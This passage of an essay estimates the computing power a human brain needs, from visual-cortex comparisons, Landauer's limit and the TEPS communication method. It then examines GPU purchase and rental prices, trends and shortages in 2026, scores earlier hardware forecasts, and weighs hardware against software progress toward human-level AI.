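| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The lowest and highest figures differ by four and a half orders of magnitude. The extra computation accounts for two of these, the share of the visual cortex in use for one and a half, and the size of the visual cortex for one. Carlsmith calls the first two guesses "very made-up". The share in use may not have a true value, since the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and nobody knows how to divide its capacity among these functions.

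The estimate of the visual cortex's size is easier to improve. Carlsmith measures that size as a share of all the brain's neurons, most of which are in the cerebellum. If the right comparison is the cortex's 16 billion neurons rather than the brain's 86 billion, every share rises about fivefold and every estimate falls by the same factor. That would move the hardware date about three years earlier. The top of his range puts 8.6 billion neurons in the visual cortex, more than half of the cortex's total, which looks too high. A few days of work with published cell counts should settle whether it is.

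Carlsmith finds the result useful mainly as a check on the upper end of his baseline. To get an estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, he has to assume that the classifier uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to model 1% of V1. That is possible, but having to assume this makes him doubt that his baseline is far too low.

### What newer vision models would change

The multiplier of 10 to 1,000 accounts for everything EfficientNet-B2 does worse than people. It processes smaller images than the visual cortex, distinguishes fewer categories, and misclassifies pictures that would not confuse a person, including some deliberately altered in small ways to cause errors. A forecaster could use vision models from 2025 and 2026 to replace this guess with a measurement, by finding one that matches people on those harder tests and counting its FLOP.

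Suppose such a model has a billion parameters, divides each picture into 256 patches, and uses every parameter for one multiplication and one addition per patch. It would then need about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per picture, 500 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. With the middle row's share of the brain, the total is 5 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If the model succeeded, that would show only that this much computation is enough, since a smaller model might do as well.

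This could remove up to two of the four and a half orders of magnitude, or eight of the eighteen years. It would not help the forecaster guess what share of the brain to compare with the model, and might make that guess harder. A model that can also describe a scene or answer questions about it does more than classify, so the forecaster would have to match it to a larger share of the brain.

### What twenty watts allows

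Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, known as Landauer's principle. An ordinary addition erases information because the computer keeps the sum and discards the two numbers, and nobody can recover them from the sum alone. The minimum energy per bit depends only on temperature. At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero:

- energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules
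- 20 watts ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and the brain uses roughly 20 watts. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's limit is about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erases 8 bits, and about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits that chips use today, which implies hundreds of erased bits per FLOP.

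None of these figures is a strict ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the limit applies to erasing bits and the brain may not work by anything like FLOP. For example, two currents in a dendrite add simply by merging, but a computer has to calculate their sum. In theory, a machine can also perform arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits if it keeps enough intermediate results to run backwards, and the extra work and memory are manageable. So a brain that erases 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or far fewer, could in principle do something that takes a conventional computer more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to reproduce.

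Various experts told Carlsmith that the true requirement was very unlikely to exceed the energy limit, though not all of them agreed. Some argued that the brain's algorithms probably erase many bits for each FLOP needed to imitate them. Others argued from the brain's hardware, which gives off far more heat than an ideal machine would. Carlsmith finds the hardware arguments stronger, and the baseline figures support that view. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses per second, the brain's energy supply is enough to erase at least 7 million bits per arrival. The true requirement would exceed the limit only if each arrival took more than 7 million FLOP to model, and even the seven-layer imitation of a pyramidal cell used about 2 million.

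The limit is therefore most useful against the highest estimates. It counts against two of Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels of brain emulation, at 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. It does not constrain the baseline of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is nearly five orders of magnitude below the limit of 7 × 10²¹. At the baseline's prices, a machine as fast as the limit would not fall to $1,000 until about 2055.

### Counting messages

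The communication method starts from the fact that large computers often spend more time and energy moving data than doing arithmetic. The problem grows with size, because doubling the number of processors more than doubles the number of connections needed for them all to communicate quickly.

AI Impacts suspected that the brain has the same problem. It also thought the brain's communication would be easier to estimate than its computation, because spikes carry nearly all long-distance signals and neuroscientists can count spikes without knowing what they mean.

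To gauge how much the brain devotes to communication, AI Impacts estimated the share of its energy that goes to sending signals along axons. Using Lennie's energy budget, it put this share at 10% or more, which includes a guess about how much of the energy for resting voltages goes to axons. If axons use a third of the energy for signalling and no other energy is counted, the share is about 4% with Lennie's figures and 23% with those of Yu and colleagues. The brain clearly uses a good deal of energy to communicate, but that does not establish that communication limits what it can do, since it uses energy for synapses too.

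AI Impacts chose traversed edges per second (TEPS) as a measure that applies to both brains and computers. The unit comes from Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by connections, called edges. The benchmark program builds a huge random graph, picks 64 starting nodes, and searches outward from each one, first to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, until it has reached everything it can. The score is the number of edges in the part of the graph it searched, divided by the time taken.

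In the brain, neurons are the nodes, synapses are the edges, and a spike arriving at a synapse traverses an edge:

- synapses × average firing rate = TEPS
- low: 1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 Hz = 1.8 × 10¹³ TEPS
- high: 3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 Hz = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The high figure is 36 times the low one, with a factor of 1.8 coming from synapse counts and a factor of 20 from firing rates. Firing rates therefore account for about five of the six years that this range adds to a forecast. The ranges that now look best, 1.5 to 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.3 to 3 Hz, give 4.5 × 10¹³ to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ TEPS for the brain. This new range is about as wide as the earlier one, but its centre is more than twice as high.

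AI Impacts valued the method as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation. It is independent of Moravec's estimate, which does not count synapses, but much less independent of Carlsmith's baseline, because the brain's TEPS is the same number as his spikes through synapses per second. A mistake about firing rates would make both wrong by the same factor.

### From TEPS to FLOP/s and back

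To compare its result with other estimates, AI Impacts had to convert TEPS to FLOP/s. *The cost of TEPS*, also by AI Impacts, compared the Graph500 scores of the top eight machines with their speed at arithmetic and found 1 to 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or typically 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. At that rate, the brain's TEPS correspond to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This conversion in effect replaces Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse with 500 to 600. The new range reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in the supercomputers of the early 2010s, and the brain may balance them differently. The eight machines were also not fully independent evidence, because one IBM design, Blue Gene/Q, dominated the top of the ranking.

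The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS has since changed. MEXT's *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings by Japan's science ministry, gives Fugaku 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. RIKEN (2025), the research institute that operates Fugaku, reports about 204 trillion TEPS. That is nearly 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS, four times the old ratio, and it would raise the estimate for the brain to between 4 × 10¹⁶ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with no new evidence about brains. The ratio also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, as a reader pointed out in a comment on AI Impacts' page. The processors in LineShine, the Chinese machine that ranked first for arithmetic in June 2026, perform twice as many FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones.

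Paul Christiano's version of the communication method gives a figure at least a hundred times below the TEPS range. He loosely estimated the brain's capacity to move information and thought it looked comparable or inferior to a V100's, which suggests that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough. Carlsmith, who vetted neither estimate, adds that Christiano's argument gets more complicated once memory and energy are included.

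The exchange rate is more informative in the other direction, as a test of whether the baseline describes a machine that could work. When a spike reaches 5,000 synapses, a program that copies the brain's wiring must look up 5,000 weights and add each one to the voltage of the right neuron. The additions take 5,000 FLOP, which is trivial for a modern chip. The lookups are slow because the data are at scattered addresses in memory or on other processors. Fugaku can perform about 2,200 FLOP in the time it takes to traverse one edge, but the baseline requires only 1 to 100 FLOP per edge. If Fugaku ran such a program at its benchmark speed, over 95% of its arithmetic capacity would be unused.

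A forecaster who prices only FLOP/s would then underestimate hardware costs by a factor of 22 to 2,200 and put the date 5 to 13 years too early. Memory size is less of a problem. Storing the brain's synaptic strengths and destinations would take 900 to 1,700 terabytes, and the part of Fugaku that ran the benchmark has about 4,900 terabytes, judging from Graph500's list.

All this assumes a program that simulates the brain's wiring spike by spike. Artificial neural networks avoid most of this data movement, because their regular layout lets a chip fetch a weight once and use it for many inputs. If such a network can do what the brain does, memory bandwidth is a much smaller obstacle and TEPS is the wrong unit.

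### A random graph is not a brain

AI Impacts made several assumptions to treat a spike as a traversed edge. It ignored communication inside neurons, which makes its estimate too low if dendrites matter. It also assumed that a spike carries about as much information as the message a computer sends along an edge. One of its researchers expected this second assumption to be wrong by less than a factor of two, because doubling the precision of a spike's timing adds only one bit of information.

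The brain's graph also has fewer nodes than the largest benchmark graphs, but more edges per node. Those benchmark graphs have about 2 × 10¹² nodes, twenty times the number of neurons in the brain, and each node has 32 edges on average. AI Impacts counts 3,600 to 6,400 edges per neuron, including both the synapses a neuron makes and those it receives. It did not think this difference mattered much, because the time for a search depends mainly on the total number of edges.

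It was less sure about the effect of distance. If most of the brain's connections are short, a computer could keep neighbouring neurons on the same processor and would rarely need its slow long-distance links. Entries on Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, suggest the effect could be large. The leader, a single 64-core node, reaches 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts. Ten such nodes would match AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain on about 800 watts, forty times what the brain uses. But the node reached that speed on a graph of about a billion edges, and the brain has at least 100,000 times as many.

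Each core almost certainly follows fewer edges than the score of 1.8 trillion TEPS implies, which is almost 30 billion per second, or several per clock cycle. A search needs only one route to each node, so a program that has found one can skip the node's remaining edges, but the benchmark counts them anyway. A program that delivers spikes must follow every edge, because each delivery changes a voltage. TEPS scores therefore overstate computers' performance relative to brains, possibly by a lot.

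### The 2015 price forecast

The communication method led to a forecast with dates, so it can be checked. AI Impacts took its price from Sequoia, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that led the ranking in 2014 with 23,751 GTEPS (billion TEPS). Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $5,704 an hour when spread over five years. Cheap electricity adds $395 an hour, so one GTEPS cost about $0.26 an hour, the same as on an iPad 3. The other prices AI Impacts found ran from $0.09 to $4.75, but most of the spread disappeared after AI Impacts allowed for machines that had run the benchmark on only some of their processors.

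At that price, matching the brain cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, expected the cost to fall to $100 an hour, the wage of a well-paid person, in seven to fourteen years (between 2022 and 2029). The benchmark was too new to have a price trend, so AI Impacts used the trend for FLOP/s and assumed the price would fall tenfold every four years. AI Impacts' own arithmetic gives thirteen years, rather than fourteen, for the later date.

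The current record belongs to a rentable cluster in a Dallas data centre of the cloud company CoreWeave. NVIDIA reports that the cluster reached 410 trillion TEPS using 8,192 NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. MEXT's summary ranks it first in both November 2025 and June 2026. That is about 50 GTEPS per chip, so matching AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's TEPS would take between 360 and 12,800 chips.

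NVIDIA does not give a rental price, but the forecast does not need one. Hardware matching the low estimate would cost $100 an hour if an H100 rented for 28 cents an hour. For the high estimate, the rent would have to be less than one cent an hour. The table uses an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip. For Fugaku, it spreads the $1 billion budget over five years, as AI Impacts did for Sequoia, and leaves out electricity.

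| | Sequoia | Fugaku | 8,192 H100s at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTEPS | 23,751 | 204,068 | 410,000 |
| Cost per hour | $6,100 | $22,800 | $16,400 |
| Cost per GTEPS-hour | $0.26 | $0.11 | $0.04 |
| Brain, low estimate, per hour | $4,700 | $2,000 | $720 |
| Brain, high estimate, per hour | $170,000 | $72,000 | $26,000 |

So the early end of the forecast failed, at least on the machines that lead the ranking, and the late end would require the price to fall another 250-fold by 2029. At $2 per chip, the price of TEPS has fallen by a factor of about 6.5 since 2015, while the assumed trend implied a factor of more than 400 by November 2025. The H100 rental price includes the owner's staff, buildings and profit, so the comparison slightly understates the fall, but those would not explain a gap of that size.

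The borrowed trend seems to be the main mistake. The K computer topped the arithmetic ranking in 2011 and its successor, Fugaku, did so in 2020. Both cost about $1 billion. Fugaku is 42 times as fast at arithmetic but has only 10 times the TEPS. Some of the progress in TEPS did not come from hardware. Sequoia's score rose after its first test although the machine had not changed, and NVIDIA rewrote the search so that its graphics processors could send messages to one another without involving slower general-purpose chips.

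Suppose the price of computing starts at $2 an hour per H100 in late 2025 and falls tenfold every four years. Hardware that matches the brain would then reach $100 an hour between 2029 and 2035 on the original estimate, or between about 2031 and 2037 with the newer ranges for synapses and firing rates. If the price falls only as fast as it has since 2015, even the original estimate gives 2037 to 2057. That slower rate is unreliable because it comes from two prices for very different machines, so the 2037 to 2057 range mostly shows how much the answer depends on the rate.

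### Cheaper ways to learn more

Replacing the illustrative $2 with a real price quote would take an afternoon, but it would change the conclusion about the early date only if the quote were about seven times lower.

A few weeks would be better spent testing spike delivery directly than relying on graph search. A programmer could rent some graphics processors, simulate neurons that each have 5,000 synapses and fire at about 1 Hz, and measure how many spikes per second the machine delivers. Running the simulation first with random connections and then with mostly short ones, in proportions taken from public maps of brain wiring, would show how much the pattern of connections affects speed. The result would be a price per spike delivered, which the 2015 forecast needed but had to approximate with TEPS.

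## What computing power costs and how fast the price falls

The baseline calculation used the $10,000 that a V100 cost in 2020 and assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years. Computing power has a market price, but the price per FLOP/s depends on what a forecaster includes. The forecaster can use the price of buying a chip or renting one, and can count the chip alone or add the server, the building and the electricity. To convert a purchase price into an hourly cost, the forecaster must guess how many years the chip will be useful. The chip's speed also depends on the numerical precision used and on how much of the advertised maximum a real program reaches.

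### A hundredfold range at one date

*Current FLOPS prices* (2015), a page that AI Impacts kept updating, gives a price of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) for November 2017. The low figure is based on graphics processors' list prices and theoretical peak speeds. AI Impacts thought such peaks were anywhere from slightly optimistic to ten times too high, so the real price behind the low figure could be as much as $0.30.

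List prices also leave out the rest of the computer. In 2015, AI Impacts found that a complete server cost 36% more than the four processors inside it. Three years of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 13% to the cost of the hardware.

The high figure of $3 per GFLOPS comes partly from AI Impacts' 2015 estimate for graphics processors, which was 10 to 100 times its new estimate. AI Impacts did not believe that prices had fallen so far in two years, but it could not fully explain the difference, so it kept $3 as an upper limit. Top supercomputers also cost about $3 per GFLOPS.

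AI Impacts used the 2015 figure to estimate that brain-equivalent hardware cost between $2 and $700 billion an hour. If the figure was ten times too high, the whole range was too, and the dates calculated from it were about four years too late.

### Renting a brain's worth of computing

The H100, the NVIDIA chip in the record-holding Graph500 cluster, is a good current example because many prices for it have been published. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts its purchase price at $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's performance figures imply a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, so one H100 running at peak speed would probably be enough.

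At that price and speed, an H100 costs $0.026 per GFLOPS, hardly less than AI Impacts' lowest figure for 2017, eight years earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 figure is for consumer graphics cards, while the H100 is a data-centre chip with much faster memory and links to other chips.

Rents vary even more than purchase prices. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median posted price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026, or $3.26 for customers who reserve one in advance. Customers may pay less than the posted price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. Spheron, which rents out chips, listed prices as high as $12.29 in its comparison *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026).

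| Way of paying for one H100 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Buy the chip alone and use it constantly for five years | $0.59 |
| Buy it with a server and electricity and use it constantly for three years | $1.52 |
| Rent it at the October transaction price | $2.74 |
| Reserve it at the median posted price | $3.26 |
| Rent it on demand at the median posted price | $3.92 |
| Rent it at the highest price that Spheron found | $12.29 |

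The second row uses AI Impacts' 2015 percentages for the server and electricity, so it is a rough estimate. Rents are higher than ownership costs because they also cover the building, the staff, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and the owner's profit.

The remaining input is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Ajeya Cotra assumed one third in her 2020 biological anchors model and later thought it had improved to around half, according to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. At 40%, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

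| Brain-compute estimate | H100s needed | Cost per hour at $2.74 | Cost per hour at $3.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1/40 | $0.07 | $0.10 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.5 | $6.85 | $9.80 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 250 | $685 | $980 |

Grace used $100 an hour as the wage of a well-paid person. On this calculation, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already costs less than a tenth of that wage, and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s costs seven to ten times the wage. The break-even point is between 1.0 and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If the true requirement is in the lower three-quarters of Carlsmith's baseline range (measured in orders of magnitude), the necessary computing power is already as cheap as human labour.

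That conclusion depends on the program. One that simulated the brain's wiring spike by spike would achieve far less than 40% utilisation, so it would need many more chips.

### How fast the price has fallen

AI Impacts based its figure of tenfold every four years on the quarter-century before 2015. More recent data mostly show prices falling more slowly. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) charts Epoch AI's data on graphics processors at 32-bit precision, using peak speeds and purchase prices adjusted for inflation. In a version of the chart redrawn by Steven Ponce, the best card of 2008 offered about 500 million FLOP/s per dollar and the best card of 2022 offered over 50 billion. That is a hundredfold improvement in fourteen years, or tenfold every seven years. Across 470 graphics processors, not only the best ones, a tenfold improvement took about eight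 years.

The chart also helps with AI Impacts' puzzle. The 2008 card cost about $2 per GFLOPS in 2024 dollars, already less than the $3 that AI Impacts estimated for 2015. Peak speed overstates the card's performance in practice, but the 2015 estimate was probably still too high.

Epoch AI's latest analysis covers the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years and a tenfold improvement every 5.8 years (90% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.5 years). NVIDIA's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which works out to almost the same rate over a longer period.

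Performance per dollar improves in bursts. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Individual chip models get cheaper much more slowly. The H100's performance per dollar rose by only a quarter in three years, so a forecaster who tracked the price of one model would miss most of the progress.

If prices fall more slowly, every other uncertainty in the calculation also spans more years. When a tenfold price drop takes 5.8 years, the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's baseline correspond to 23 years instead of 16.

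### Fewer bits and specialised chips

A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits, or in fewer bits with less precision. A chip can often do arithmetic twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Neural networks still work well with less precise numbers, so designers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and even 4. If speed doubles at each step, going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip eight times as fast in plain FLOP/s, a gain designers can make only once.

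Epoch AI avoids counting this as ordinary progress by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Whether a forecaster should make the same adjustment depends on how much precision the brain's work requires. If a synapse has only about 26 distinguishable strengths, as Bartol and colleagues estimated, 8 bits are more than enough to store each one, though the program might still need more bits to add up thousands of inputs. A forecaster who is confident that 8 bits are enough can halve the costs in the table of brain-compute estimates, if utilisation stays the same.

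Specialised chips seem to offer a larger saving. At the end of 2025, relative to an H100, Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar were:

- 1.76 for NVIDIA's GB200 and 2.33 for its GB300
- 4.38 for Amazon's Trainium2
- 5.88 for Google's TPU v6e

Part of the gap comes from how Epoch AI prices the chips. NVIDIA sells to outside customers at prices that include a high profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, and Epoch AI counts only what they pay their manufacturing partners. A customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin. In 2018, AI Impacts used a Google Cloud announcement to estimate a price of nearly $1 per GFLOPS for TPUs, which made them look more expensive than graphics processors.

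Specialisation can also improve arithmetic without improving communication. Cotra wrote that communication accounted for 70% to 80% of a graphics processor's cost, and that chips with more localised memory might cut the total cost to about a third. Such chips would help programs that mostly use nearby data much more than a simulation that sends spikes across the machine. The price of TEPS has already fallen more slowly than the price of FLOP/s.

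### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, just before rents began to rise sharply. Rents had risen since January 2026 by 160% for NVIDIA's H200, 120% for its B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent.

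Some purchase prices also rose. According to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, the price of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 in 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, an increase that large cancels about nineteen months of progress. The article attributes the increase to growing demand and a shortage of memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027.

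Strong demand for computing probably explains much of the increase in the price of renting old chips. The memory shortage could have contributed indirectly by making new chips scarcer, but it cannot explain the increase directly, since old chips already have their memory.

Electricity is too small a part of the cost of computing for its price to have much direct effect. On AI Impacts' figures, doubling the price of electricity would add an amount equal to about 13% of the hardware cost over three years. A shortage of power could raise rents more by delaying new data centres. S&P Global Energy reports an estimate that the servers manufacturers are expected to ship will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity worldwide by the end of 2030. Rents alone do not show how much of the 2026 increase came from such delays.

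Chip rents can change a lot in a few weeks. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that one index of B200 rents rose from $2.31 to $4.95 between early March and mid-April. By late November, some rents were falling. In NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an executive at a company that runs AI models says that multi-year rents for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in recent weeks. On-demand rents for the B200 fell less, by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

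Rents fell little over the longer period. For the V100, the chip in the baseline calculation, Cotra used a rent of about $1 an hour in 2020, and Sarı's median for November 2026 is $0.99. A customer who switched from V100s to H100s over those six years would have cut the rent per FLOP/s by a factor of 2.6 at Sarı's prices, or 3.6 at the October transaction price. Those figures imply a tenfold fall every eleven to fifteen years, although the comparison covers only two chips and ends during a shortage.

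Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that chip rental prices and the prices of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, moved in opposite directions in 2026. Token prices also depend on better software and on competition between AI companies, so they are a poor measure of the price of FLOP/s.

### How earlier forecasts did

In 2022, Cotra updated her hardware forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about long-term risks and related questions. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Hadshar and the institute compared Cotra's forecasts with the tournament's by converting both to FLOP per dollar, the total number of operations that a dollar buys. Cotra expected 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, and the median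 superforecaster expected 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024.

In 2023 Hadshar compared Cotra's and the superforecasters' forecasts with Epoch AI's estimate of prices at the time. The estimated price was already lower than either forecast and fell outside the superforecasters' 90% confidence interval. Hadshar concluded that Cotra's forecast would necessarily be more accurate. But this assumes that computing never becomes more expensive again and that both forecasts use the same definition of price.

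The H100 shows how much the definition matters. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that an index of H100 rents stood at $2.83 in February 2026, down from $6.62 in late 2023. One dollar then buys:

- at that rent and half of peak speed: 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- with the discount of two to three times that Cotra assumed for large companies: 1.3 to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- by purchase of the chip alone, at peak speed for three years: 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

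The first figure is close to the superforecasters' and the last is close to Cotra's. The middle figure is closest to what Cotra meant, and by that standard she was too optimistic by a factor of two to three. Newer chips would narrow the gap.

The superforecasters' near match is luck, because they were forecasting a chip's retail price, not its rental price. Over three years at peak speed, the best graphics card of 2022 would perform nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, about seven times what the superforecasters expected for 2024. Hadshar attributes part of the error to some forecasters starting from outdated prices, which led them to predict that future computing would cost more than it already did.

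Grace's 2015 forecast also looks more accurate by purchase price than by rent. She expected Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to cost $100 an hour by about 2019. Reaching that speed takes 250 V100s at 40% utilisation. In 2020 they cost $95 an hour, based on a price of $10,000 each spread over three years and excluding servers and electricity. Renting the equivalent 25 H100s still cost about $166 an hour in late 2023, and about $71 in February 2026.

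The forecasts of how fast prices will fall run to 2050 or 2100, so nobody can score them yet. They can at least be set beside recent trends:

| Trend or forecast | Period | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2015 trend | about 1990 to 2015 | 4 |
| Best graphics card, 32-bit | 2008 to 2022 | 7 |
| AI chips bought (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 5.8 |
| Rent, from V100 to H100 | 2020 to 2026 | 11 to 15 |
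| Cotra's forecast | 2025 to 2100 | 8.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 2024 to 2050 | 13.6 |

The two forecasts diverge over time. By 2050, a dollar would buy about 70 times as much computing on Cotra's path as on the superforecasters'. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run disagreement to different views on whether new technologies, such as computers that use light, will make computing much cheaper.

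### An afternoon's work, and what it leaves open

Cotra thought that, of all her numbers, her hardware forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the semiconductor industry's detailed reports, and she thought there was plenty of easy progress to make, so hardware prices are an obvious candidate for a low-effort check.

The current price of computing power is the easiest input to measure. An analyst can fix a definition and collect prices in an afternoon, and the data are improving. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for four NVIDIA chips in the United States. *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys both rental companies and their customers for its own index. Once the definition is clear, the remaining disagreement is small. If prices take 5.8 years to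 fall by a factor of ten, October's gap between advertised and transaction prices for the H100 equals about eight months of price decline.

Measuring the speed of an existing program is also cheap, because renting an H100 for a day costs about $66 at the transaction price.

Private contract prices are harder to check because most large customers negotiate long-term deals that public indexes rarely include. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* points out that the data come mostly from smaller cloud companies, while the giants account for most demand. SpaceX reportedly cut its rents for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Analysts at New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), thought this brought small customers closer to what large ones already paid, and did not see it as a collapse in prices. If large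 customers pay a third to a half of the public rent, as Cotra assumed, a forecast based on public rents is about two to three years too late.

The price per chip also depends on the size of the order. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk says that groups of up to roughly 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Running a program at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s takes only about 250 H100s at 40% utilisation, so the price for small groups applies. Training a large model can require a big cluster, and an analyst cannot calculate its price by multiplying the price of one chip by the number of chips.

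Future prices are the largest remaining uncertainty. If we start from the H100's purchase price and peak speed at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's confidence interval implies that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s will reach Moravec's threshold of $1,000 between about 2032 and 2036, compared with 2028 in the baseline calculation. For 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the range is 2041 to 2051, compared with 2036 in the baseline. These ranges still assume that a trend from only three years will continue for decades.

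A futures market would add some evidence, because traders would agree today on prices for computing at later dates. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes plans by the exchange companies CME Group and ICE to list contracts based on the price of renting chips. CME had aimed to start on 5 October 2026, but regulators had not yet approved either plan. Even if both are approved, the contracts are unlikely to extend far enough ahead to settle a forecast for the 2040s.

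## How much progress comes from hardware and how much from software

To get from a date for cheap hardware to a date for AI, a forecaster must also make an assumption about software. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, sets out the argument that Moravec and others used. The argument is that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, will make human-level processors cheap by, for example, 2040, and that those processors will lead to human-level AI within thirty years. This thirty-year allowance for software is longer than the whole uncertainty in the baseline calculation, which is 16 to 23 years depending on how fast prices fall.

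If better software can make up for slower hardware, the brain's computing power is also a less useful target. Suppose that the price of computation falls tenfold every 5.8 years, as Epoch AI found, and that better programs halve the computation a task needs every two years. Carlsmith's four orders of magnitude then correspond to about 12 years instead of 23, so answers to questions about synapses and firing rates would change the forecast date by only a little over half as much.

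AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a 30% chance that hardware able to match the brain's computation at the brain's cost already exists, a 45% chance that it arrives by 2040, and a 25% chance that it arrives later. How much we can infer about AI from these probabilities depends on software, so AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* suggests picking one narrow area of AI and measuring how much of each year's improvement comes from hardware.

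### Curves of equal performance

A good program on a slow computer can often perform as well as a poor program on a fast one. AI Impacts' *Research topic* models this tradeoff on a graph with the level of hardware on one axis and the level of software on the other. Curves on the graph connect combinations that perform equally well. At any time, developers can use any hardware up to the best available and any software up to the best known, so the feasible combinations form a rectangle. Progress in hardware or software expands the rectangle, and human-level performance becomes possible when the rectangle's corner reaches the curve for that level.

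Go provides two points on such a curve. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) describes a test of two Go programs that choose a move by playing many simulated games to the end. MoGo, one of the best programs of 2008, played about as well with 64 simulated games per move as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) also uses Go, to argue that human-level AI might need much more or much less hardware than the brain, depending on the software.

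AI Impacts listed several ways the model could fail:

- hardware and software may not have measurable "levels" that reliably give the same performance
- performance may depend heavily on other things, such as training data
- different problems may have different kinds of curves
- the curves may be too irregular to reason with
- the feasible region may not be a rectangle, for example because the best programs run badly on old machines

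Researchers can test the model by running modern software on old machines or old software on modern ones. AI Impacts expected either experiment to take about 2,000 hours if researchers had to redo the work of an earlier period, and 80 to 100 hours if they could use existing results.

### Records from six fields

Grace saved effort by collecting published results from six fields: logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Where she could, she estimated the contribution of faster computers and attributed the rest of the progress to better algorithms. The gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so software accounted for a third to a half of the total.

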